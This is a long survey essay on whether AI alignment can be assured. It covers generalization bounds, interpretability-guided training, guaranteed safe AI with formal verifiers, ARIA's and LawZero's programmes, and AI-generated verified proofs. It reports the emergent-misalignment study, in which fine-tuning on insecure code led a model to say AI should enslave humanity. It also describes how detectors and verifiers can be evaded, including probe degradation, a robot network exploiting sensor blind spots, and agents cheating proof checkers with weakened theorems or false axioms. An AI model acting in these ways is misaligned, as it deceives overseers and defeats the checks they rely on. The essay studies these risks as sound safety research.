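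Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens instead of whole documents as examples, which made *n* far larger. This let them use longer model descriptions and still prove an error of at most 47.5 per cent for a compressed version of LLaMA2-7B, a model that people actually used. The bound applies only to freshly drawn next tokens in passages already in the dataset, not to new passages. The guarantee for the 70-billion-parameter version was weaker, at 58.3 per cent, because that model takes more bits to describe.

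That was awkward, since larger models usually predict new text better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the bound should tighten with size if the training data grow in proportion. The errors of larger models vary less from one token to the next, and rounding their parameters reduces their accuracy less. The bound was still loose. In a typical case it allowed the error on new text to be about 1.8 units higher than the training error, which was itself about 2. Random guessing has an error of about 11 on the same scale.

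Qiu and colleagues shortened the descriptions by recording how a model learned instead of its final parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a "teacher" trained on real data picks the ones the student learns from. The list of picks is enough to recreate the student, and each pick takes few bits if the two models' predictions are already close. By this measure, larger models need fewer bits to reach the same performance. The guarantee applies to the student, which is an imperfect copy of the teacher.

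Generalization bounds now also cover reinforcement learning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with a program checking each answer. They let one model explore freely, then trained a copy with very few adjustable numbers to reproduce its skills. The copy kept 84 to 97 per cent of the first model's accuracy, and its guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of its measured accuracy.

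### New examples from the same source

All of these guarantees depend on future cases statistically resembling the training cases. Suppose a taxi company trains its fare model on a thousand rides, all 2 kilometres long. Several simple formulas fit those rides perfectly, and each has a low error bound because its description is short. These bounds hold for 2-kilometre rides but don't cover 10-kilometre rides, for which the formulas give different fares.

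The guarantee for a safety judge also stops holding if the developer updates the chatbot or its standing instructions, or if users start sending different kinds of prompt. Developers can widen the guarantee by including attacks and long conversations in the sample. Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for a new kind of task, but it requires labelled examples of that task, so it amounts to an ordinary test. Neither approach covers situations that nobody has thought to sample, and a guarantee of alignment would have to cover those too.

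### What theories of training can predict

Developers do forecast some results of training before they pay for it. Finzi and colleagues build on a "scaling law", which says that a language model's average prediction error is close to

*E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. If α is 0.35, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 22 per cent.

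The description lengths that Qiu and colleagues calculate also predict when a model will start to memorise. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training error kept falling, but the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data and then got worse.

These theories predict averages, not what a model will do in a rare situation. In a newer line of research called patterning, researchers try to work out which training data would produce a chosen internal structure. In one toy task, a network could learn either of two methods for checking whether brackets match, and both were perfect on the training examples. Researchers could choose which method it learned by giving some examples more weight. The taxi company needs this kind of control, but patterning has worked only on small models and simple structures, and the researchers had to know the alternatives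 in advance.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 further examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

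The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect didn't arise when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational examples contained the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something broader from examples of an assistant harming users without telling them.

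A generalisation bound would not have helped here. It would have correctly implied that the model would write insecure code in response to new programming requests, but it would not have applied to questions about ruling the world, which came from a different distribution.

The 20 per cent figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because the researchers picked the eight questions. The effect was also weaker in most other models and fairly easy to undo. OpenAI researchers later found a feature for a "toxic persona" that drove much of the behaviour, and they restored a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. But they knew what to look for because of the earlier experiment. A developer who had trained a model on flawed code and tested only its coding ability would have missed the problem.

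### The case that training gives close control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, that developers have far more influence over a network than anyone has over a person or an animal. Parents shape a child's brain with occasional praise and punishment, without being able to read it. Developers can read every parameter of a network, and gradient descent calculates how to change each one to reduce the error. A language model gets this feedback at every word of its main training. Developers can also copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times and erase its memory of each attempt.

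In a comment on *thoughts on ai is easy to control by pope and belrose*, Belrose said the argument assumes only that developers will align future systems by "white-box optimization", which adjusts the parameters directly, rather than relying on prompts or on carrots and sticks. Belrose said it doesn't depend on those systems resembling language models. Another participant wanted a better reason to expect that people could use aligned systems to align more capable ones, beyond a feeling that repeated design and testing should work.

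Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic partly because they compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to fail in the same way, by producing systems that behave well in training but have goals other than the intended ones.

Some critics answer that training is more like selective breeding than like human evolution. Developers choose the data and the rewards, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. Dogs have become much friendlier to people than wolves are, even though breeders, unlike developers using gradient descent, had to wait for useful variations to appear by chance.

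Breeding is the better comparison for how much developers can choose, but selecting for one trait can have unwanted side effects. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. And a dog's good behaviour at home doesn't show what it would do if it were much cleverer than its owner.

Changing the analogy also doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, which is that many different motives can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that wants to help people and one that wants their approval may give identical answers as long as people can check them, so both have the same error and gradient descent has nothing to correct. In *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, Soares agrees that having the parameters is a reason for hope, but sees a huge gap between having them and understanding them, which interpretability research is closing only slowly.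 He also expects this understanding to help people build more capable systems before it helps them build aligned ones.

The insecure-code experiment gives some support to both sides. Further training quickly repaired the model, as Belrose and Pope would expect, but someone first had to notice that it needed repair.

### Choosing what a model learns

Access to the parameters would be more useful if developers could see what a model was about to learn from each training example. Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes to show them this and let them choose what the model keeps, an approach the company calls intentional design. Developers would still train the network on data rather than write it by hand.

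The essay gives the example of a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic but also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into labelled directions. For each feature, Goodfire calculates how far the gradient points along that feature's direction, multiplies the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. The results list what training on the text would strengthen or weaken. For the pirate text, the list includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

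If a user complains about the pirate speech, developers can look up the features with pirate labels and try to block the corresponding changes. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the training text still contains "Arr". A model that doesn't produce it still has an error, and gradient descent reduces that error through some other direction. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay doesn't describe them. Goodfire would eventually like a language model with a written constitution to review every update and decide what to keep.

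Such a system might have caught the insecure-code problem if the list had shown a toxic persona growing stronger. This would have required the autoencoder to find that feature and the feature's label to be correct. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points often find different features, so a developer couldn't count on finding this one.

Goodfire's main practical result concerns hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The company trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect hallucinations, and then used its outputs as rewards. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training couldn't earn rewards by rearranging its activations. Goodfire reports that this worked well over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. In a separate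 paper, Goodfire reports a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations for a 12-billion-parameter Google model, with the probe also used while the model ran. Goodfire sells interpretability technology and announced a new round of investment that same month, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

Many safety researchers would rather keep interpretability for testing, because training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable. Suppose a model makes 100 false statements and a probe catches 90 of them. If training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the others, 20 remain, and the probe catches 10 of them. The model has improved, but the probe's detection rate has fallen from 90 per cent to 50, even though the model never learned to evade it. People can measure this decline for hallucinations by checking the facts, but for a hidden motive, the probe might be their only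 evidence.

Goodfire suggests using low-compute interpretability tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test. It concedes that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks store information, so if one misses a flaw, the others may too. The company also says its proposed solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

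## Can an opaque network be made safe by checking its actions against a formal model?

Developers who can't predict what training will produce could leave the network opaque and refuse to carry out anything it proposes until a separate program has shown that the proposal is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this approach guaranteed safe AI. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are among the co-authors. The approach has three components:

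- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that an action, or a whole policy for choosing actions, meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This approach differs from most proofs about neural networks so far because it uses a world model. The proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for example, included no model of how aircraft fly.

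### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a trained network drives a warehouse robot at up to 1 metre per second. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model assumes that the brakes stop the robot within 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres, and that people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

Every tenth of a second, the network proposes a motor command and the verifier checks the distance to the nearest person. While the robot brakes, it covers at most 0.25 metres and the person at most 1 metre, so the robot will stop in time if they are at least 1.25 metres apart when braking starts. In the tenth of a second before the next check, the robot covers at most 0.1 metres and the person at most 0.2. The verifier therefore accepts a command only if the gap is at least 1.55 metres, and otherwise applies the brakes. After an accepted command,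 at least 1.25 metres remain at the next check, so the robot can still stop in time.

This proof covers every command the network could propose, without relying on any information about the network's parameters. People designed the specification, the world model, the verifier and the brakes, and only the network is trained. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". If they are right, the sceptic's first premise, that strong assurance requires knowing why a system works, applies to the check but not to the network.

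The world model allows every path a person could take within the speed limit, rather than predicting which one they will take. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible. But if people may run at 6 metres per second, the same calculation gives a minimum gap of 3.95 metres, and the robot would hardly move in a busy warehouse.

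### When the world model is wrong

The sensor that measures the gap can also fail. Suppose the engineers include its failures in the world model and prove that, if the model is right, the chance of the robot hitting someone during a shift is at most one in a million. They also estimate that one shift in a thousand breaks one of the model's assumptions, perhaps because oil on the floor makes the brakes slower. The proof doesn't apply to those shifts, so the engineers have to allow for a collision in every one of them. The total probability is then at most

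0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. A stronger proof would hardly change this. If the engineers lowered the proved limit from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would fall only to 0.001000001. To get the total close to one in a million, they would need a world model that is wrong in no more than about one shift in a million.

The real risk is lower, since most oil spills don't lead to collisions, but the engineers can rely on this only if they model what happens after a spill. The risk also accumulates. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance that the proof applies throughout 1,000 shifts could be as low as 37 per cent.

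The estimate of one in a thousand also needs evidence. By the rule of three, 3,000 shifts without a broken assumption would support it, so the guarantee still depends partly on testing. That test could become misleading if the network keeps learning. Suppose the sensor tends to miss people standing behind pallets wrapped in plastic. A network rewarded for fast deliveries may learn to use the aisles with those pallets more often, because the verifier stops the robot less often there. The assumption about the sensor would then fail more often than it did in the test, although nobody trained the network to evade the check.

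### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained, opaque simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against scientists' models | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
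| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical rules that use trained networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same, also using internal states |
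| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The warehouse robot's verifier is at level 10, but its specification and world model are only at about level 3. The worked bound shows why a high level for the verifier can't make up for a low level for the specification or world model.

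The safety check can also depend on training. World models at levels 1 and 2 are trained, and specifications at level 4 contain trained networks. Someone who distrusts the robot's network because it is trained has a similar reason to distrust a trained world model. The main difference is that a world model only has to predict, and people can compare its predictions with what happens.

### The British programme

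ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. According to the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), ARIA originally wanted to show powerful AI doing useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that provides such guarantees. The University of Oxford announced in April 2025 that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees for particular applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

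The programme changed direction in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team's work to mathematical tools.

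ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. According to its web page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

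The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software along with machine-checked proofs. ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a firewall proven correct. It would protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

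Less has been reported on physical systems. A team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners, but it gives no failure rates or proven limits for an AI system managing a real supply chain.

ARIA's reasons for the change concern timing and politics, so they don't show that a gatekeeper can't work. But the programme will now produce much less evidence about whether one can. A proof about a firewall made by an AI system covers only the firewall, just as the seL4 proof covers only the kernel, and it doesn't limit what the AI system does elsewhere. The system's alignment does matter less, though, because a program with a valid proof meets its specification whoever wrote it. Ammann warns that trust then concentrates in the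 specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

### Scientist AI

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a safeguard in which the world model is itself a trained network. This network is the core of a system called Scientist AI. It estimates how probable a statement is, given the evidence in its training data. LawZero's *Research* also describes a generator that proposes ideas for this neutral estimator to assess.

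Two features of the training are meant to stop the estimator from developing goals of its own. First, the training data distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effect on the world. If a developer published predictions and rewarded those that came true, a prediction that a bank will fail could earn a reward by frightening the bank's customers and causing the failure. Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data, so its predictions can't earn rewards this way.

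The safeguard compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in log-odds, where a probability *p* has log-odds of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the log-odds would rise by about ln 2, or 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

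Small increases in risk can add up even when every answer passes the check. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 and the effects accumulate, the total increase of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. This would raise a probability of one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues accept this and treat the safety of a whole sequence of answers as a separate condition that someone must check or assume.

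In their main theorem, they prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous estimator is at most *C* × *R*. An estimator is dangerous if it would let through too much risk over its whole period of use. To find *R*, we would sort randomly initialised networks into groups with similar training error and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share is at most *C* × *R* in every group, so it is at most *C* × *R* overall.

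Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem gives no figure for any real network. They argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the safeguard misjudged 100 turns of conversation with each user, making 10,000 errors in all. If each error occurred independently in 1 per cent of networks, the share of networks making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

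That figure is only an illustration, and it is so small because it assumes independence, which the theorem does not. If 1 per cent of networks treat flattery as harmless, and that one mistake is enough to cause all 10,000 errors, then *R* is at least 1 per cent. The insecure-code experiment, in which training on a narrow task changed a model's answers to unrelated questions, is a reason to take such shared causes seriously.

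Designers also have to say what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues let them do so in ordinary language, which the estimator interprets, so the specification is close to level 2 in the table. Dalrymple and colleagues would also put this kind of world model at level 2. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents built on top of the estimator. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and falls short of an absolute guarantee. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products will first be used to block risky actions by other companies' models.

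### Dickson and Omohundro

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of plans to make AI safe through formal proofs, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which to prove how a machine will behave. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that the known laws of physics describe everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits.

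Dickson is right that knowing the complete laws of physics doesn't provide a usable calculation. Nobody can work out a robot's braking distance on a wet floor from particle physics, so engineers measure it and add a margin. But the proof about the warehouse robot requires only an upper limit on that distance, which this method can provide. For machines like this, Omohundro's argument is stronger.

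Dickson's objection is much stronger in biology. Designers could build a DNA synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA to order) that provably refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that it refuses every sequence that could harm someone, they would need a model that predicts disease from DNA, which biologists don't have.

Dickson also doubted that anyone could measure the state of the world well enough to support a proof about what happens next. This is a serious problem for long forecasts, in which small errors can grow, but it matters less for a system that keeps measuring. The robot's verifier checks at most 0.6 seconds ahead, and if the sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres, engineers can add 5 centimetres to the required gap. The problem remains serious for an AI system that plans a country's energy supply for the next twenty years, because it can't correct itself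 ten times a second.

Dickson's remaining objection, that proofs about the world differ from proofs about code, resembles Fetzer's point about physical machines. A warehouse that receives a robot with a safety proof must still inspect its brakes, and keep inspecting them as they wear.

Omohundro replied that designers should build systems so that proofs about them are possible. An untrusted AI system would submit code, designs or control actions with proofs, and a trusted program would check the proofs before anyone used the submission. The trusted program can be simple, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of handwritten code are enough.

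Checking a network's actions against a formal model is a good way to make software meet a specification of its own behaviour, but a weaker way to prevent harm to other systems. A participant in the discussion imagined a program that sends someone else's database server a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of every system the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. Omohundro said he was focused on protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI, which is roughly what ARIA's programme now focuses on too. He agreed that an AI system hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

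Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the system needs a model accurate enough for only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might propose. The system's own model may also be unreadable. Their more convincing argument is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that others can challenge them.

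### Tasks with and without a usable model

World models are most usable when an action's relevant effects stay within a system that people can describe. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to behave the same way as the old one and to lack certain security flaws.

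An electricity grid is hard to predict exactly because demand and the weather vary, but engineers have equations for how voltage and frequency respond, measure both continuously, and can set numerical limits for them. A driverless car is harder to model than a grid because other people use the road. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a written rulebook for the conditions that the world model covers. If monitors detected that the car had left those conditions, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

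A safe fallback for when the verifier rejects an action is as important as the formal model. Stopping is an option for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight. Bengio and colleagues' safeguard assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't always true. If someone asks a chatbot whether their chest pain is serious, not answering may be the most dangerous response.

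Open-ended advice lacks almost everything that makes the robot easy to check. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job. The effects of the answer depend on their savings, their health and their next employer, and may take years to appear. People may also disagree about whether someone who ends up poorer but happier has been harmed.

The cautious method that worked in the warehouse fails when the system gives advice. If the world model allows the reader to respond in any way, every possible answer could lead to a harmful response, so the verifier will reject even "talk it over with a friend". For the verifier to accept any advice, the world model has to rule out some responses as too unlikely. That requires a theory of how people react to what they read, and the best available substitute is another trained language model, which would be a world model at level 1.

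Dalrymple and colleagues consider a different rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This would avoid having to predict the reader's life, but it would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, as a proof about deception would.

Developers can still check parts of what a chatbot does. They could prove that a medical chatbot never displays a dose above the maximum in a published table, or that an agent can't transfer money without a person's approval. A chatbot that obeys both rules could still persuade a patient to stop taking a medicine they need.

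## Can trained networks be split into small parts or replaced by ordinary programs?

Checking every action against a formal model does not make the network itself smaller or less opaque. Two other proposals would shrink the opaque part. One is to divide the work among narrow AI systems whose results people can inspect. The other is to use a trained network to discover a method, then run that method as an ordinary program that people or machines can verify.

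### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed picturing advanced AI as a large collection of systems that each do one kind of job, rather than as a single mind pursuing a goal. He called this comprehensive AI services. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, however much it knew about history or engineering, because it stops when the translation is finished, while a system told to make as much money as possible, indefinitely, would not. General intelligence would belong to the whole collection, which could include services that do AI research.

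The company Conjecture proposed a similar way to build products. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aims at "predictably boundable systems", which the company considers a far simpler goal than a fully aligned general AI. On its website, Conjecture recommends training models for specific, predictable tasks, assembling systems from components and using language models sparingly. The company withheld most technical details, so outsiders can't judge how capable such a system would be.

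The industry has mostly built foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks, rather than a separate system for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected these models. Many of today's AI services are the same few models with different instructions, so services that use the same model share its flaws even if their tasks are bounded.

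Modularity has worked well in one narrow field, the formal verification of code. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system that runs up to 64 copies of one Anthropic model at a time. Each copy works separately on part of a proof and returns a finished piece, a counterexample or a partial finding. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies in total. The copies are as opaque as any language model, but a small program checks the assembled proof. No such program exists to check a market forecast or a medical opinion.

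### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price a textbook about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate a $50 book passes $20 million after 55 rounds. The textbook's price reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

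Both programs obeyed a sensible-looking rule, "never charge more than twice the competitor's price," but it didn't limit the pair because each price depended on the other. A rule of "never charge more than $200" would have limited both programs, however they interacted. Splitting a system into parts therefore helps only if someone proves properties of the parts that together imply the property they want for the whole. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) likewise calls for verifying how critical systems fit together as well as each system separately.

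### From a network to an adder

Tegmark and Omohundro mainly propose that powerful AI systems stop running neural networks. They argue that networks are good at learning because gradient descent can adjust their parameters a little at a time, and that this advantage ends when training does. After that, an ordinary program could do the same job and come with a proof. A language model could write the program directly, or another AI system could extract it from the trained network.

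Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for very small networks with a method called MIPS. One of their networks adds two binary numbers. It reads one column of digits at a time, starting with the ones, and carries two numbers of its own from each column to the next. MIPS turns it into a program as follows:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that adds perfectly in tests.
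2. It simplifies the parameters. Many sets of parameters give the same outputs, as with the two taxi models that multiplied 1 by 3 and 0.1 by 30, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It records the two carried numbers over many examples. About 10,000 recorded pairs fall into four tight clusters, so the network has only four states, which two bits can represent.
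4. It lists the next state for each of the four states and each of the four possible columns, a table of 16 rows. It then tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters with two bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.

The result is a few lines of Python. If *c* and *d* are the digits in a column and *b* is the second bit from the previous column, the program writes 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and sets the new *b* to 1 when at least two of them are. So *b* is the carry, and the network had learned the method that children learn at school. Here the program adds 3 and 1:

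| Column | *c* | *d* | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom, the digits are 100, which is binary for 4.

The researchers translated the program into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-digit binary numbers. A computer could have tried all of the roughly one million pairs, but the same reasoning works for numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, not the network. Users of the program don't need to worry about a mistake in the extraction, because a program that added wrongly could not have been proved correct.

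MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed at extraction. Noise in some networks put a few wrong entries in the table. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities instead of separate states. The extracted programs aren't always readable. The one that adds up the last five numbers in a list uses constants such as 472 and 480, and few readers would guess what it does.

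Later work is still on this scale. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a type of transformer for program extraction that performs about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share and also handles continuous values. *Weight Oracles* (2026) taught a language model to work out a small transformer's answers from its parameters with 99 per cent accuracy, but that transformer had one layer and read four tokens at a time.

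### Programs that come with proofs

Asking a language model to write the program has worked much better. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into the code, the specification and the proof. On VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems published in May 2026, the best model at the time got the code right on its first attempt for 92 per cent of problems, the specification for 48 per cent, the proof for 14 per cent and all three for 5 per cent.

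By October, the proofs were no longer the obstacle. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for the 1,007 problems, and it proved all 1,325 theorems needed. The researchers work for a company that sells verification, but Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, accepted every proof.

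One problem is to reverse the digits of a whole number, returning 0 if the result is too large for the computer's 32-bit format. The program moves digits one at a time from one number to another. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The model had to find a statement that stays true at every step, in this case that continuing from the current pair always leads to the same final answer. It then proved that each step keeps the statement true, so the proof covers all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The proof took about two minutes and 150 lines.

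EasyProver has done nearly as well on other tests. The table compares late-2026 results with earlier ones, which often allowed fewer or different kinds of attempt:

| Benchmark | Contents | Earlier result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Hand-written programming tasks | 4.9% | 189 of 189 |
| AlgoVeri | Classic algorithms | 62.3% | 77 of 77 |
| NTP4VC | Conditions from industrial verification | 3.0% | 597 of 600 |
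| CLEVER | Short programming exercises | 54.0% | 113 of 143 |
| VeriContest | Contest problems in the language Rust | 14% | 1,007 of 1,007 |
| AEGIS | New statements about translated Rust programs | – | 1,054 of 2,000 |

EasyProver's scores on the first four include refutations, in which it proved that a statement was false. There were nine of these on NTP4VC.

Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because the older benchmarks had become too easy. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 84 per cent of those about special cases but only 31 per cent of those setting out a program's full contract. A comparison in *P³* (2026) shows that most of the older benchmarks also consist of single functions rather than whole software libraries.

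Opus 5.5's proofs for VeriContest took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost a median of $1.20, or $1,792 for the whole set. Serbanuta and colleagues later had a cheaper model try each theorem first, which reduced the recorded total to $643. At these prices, cost is no longer a good reason to leave a short program unproved. Contest problems are much smaller than an operating system's kernel, though, so we can't infer from these prices what the seL4 proof, which took about 20 person-years, would cost today.

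### The Unique Games Conjecture

The cost of difficult mathematical proofs has also fallen. The Unique Games Conjecture states, roughly, that problems in which many constraints must be satisfied at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would do, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture, with a version in Lean, among hundreds of other results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. OpenAI had earlier published ten results at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how much it spent on problems it failed to solve.

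Almost nobody understood the proofs when they appeared. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She called its central construction "some alien craziness". The Lean version still let people accept the theorem before they understood the argument. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean versions "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

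This is strong evidence against the sceptic's first premise, that strong assurance depends on knowing why something works. But mathematicians had stated the conjecture precisely long before OpenAI's model proved it, and nobody has stated precisely what it means for an AI system to be aligned.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker tests each step, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author is honest, careless or hostile. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI may therefore write the program and the proof "but not the proof-checker". They cite a checker that is only 300 lines of Python.

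An AI agent that can edit the whole file can still cheat by weakening the theorem, adding a false axiom or leaving a placeholder where the proof should be. EasyProver therefore fixes the theorem in advance, allows only listed axioms and rejects placeholders. People still have to trust Lean's core, the axioms and the theorem statement.

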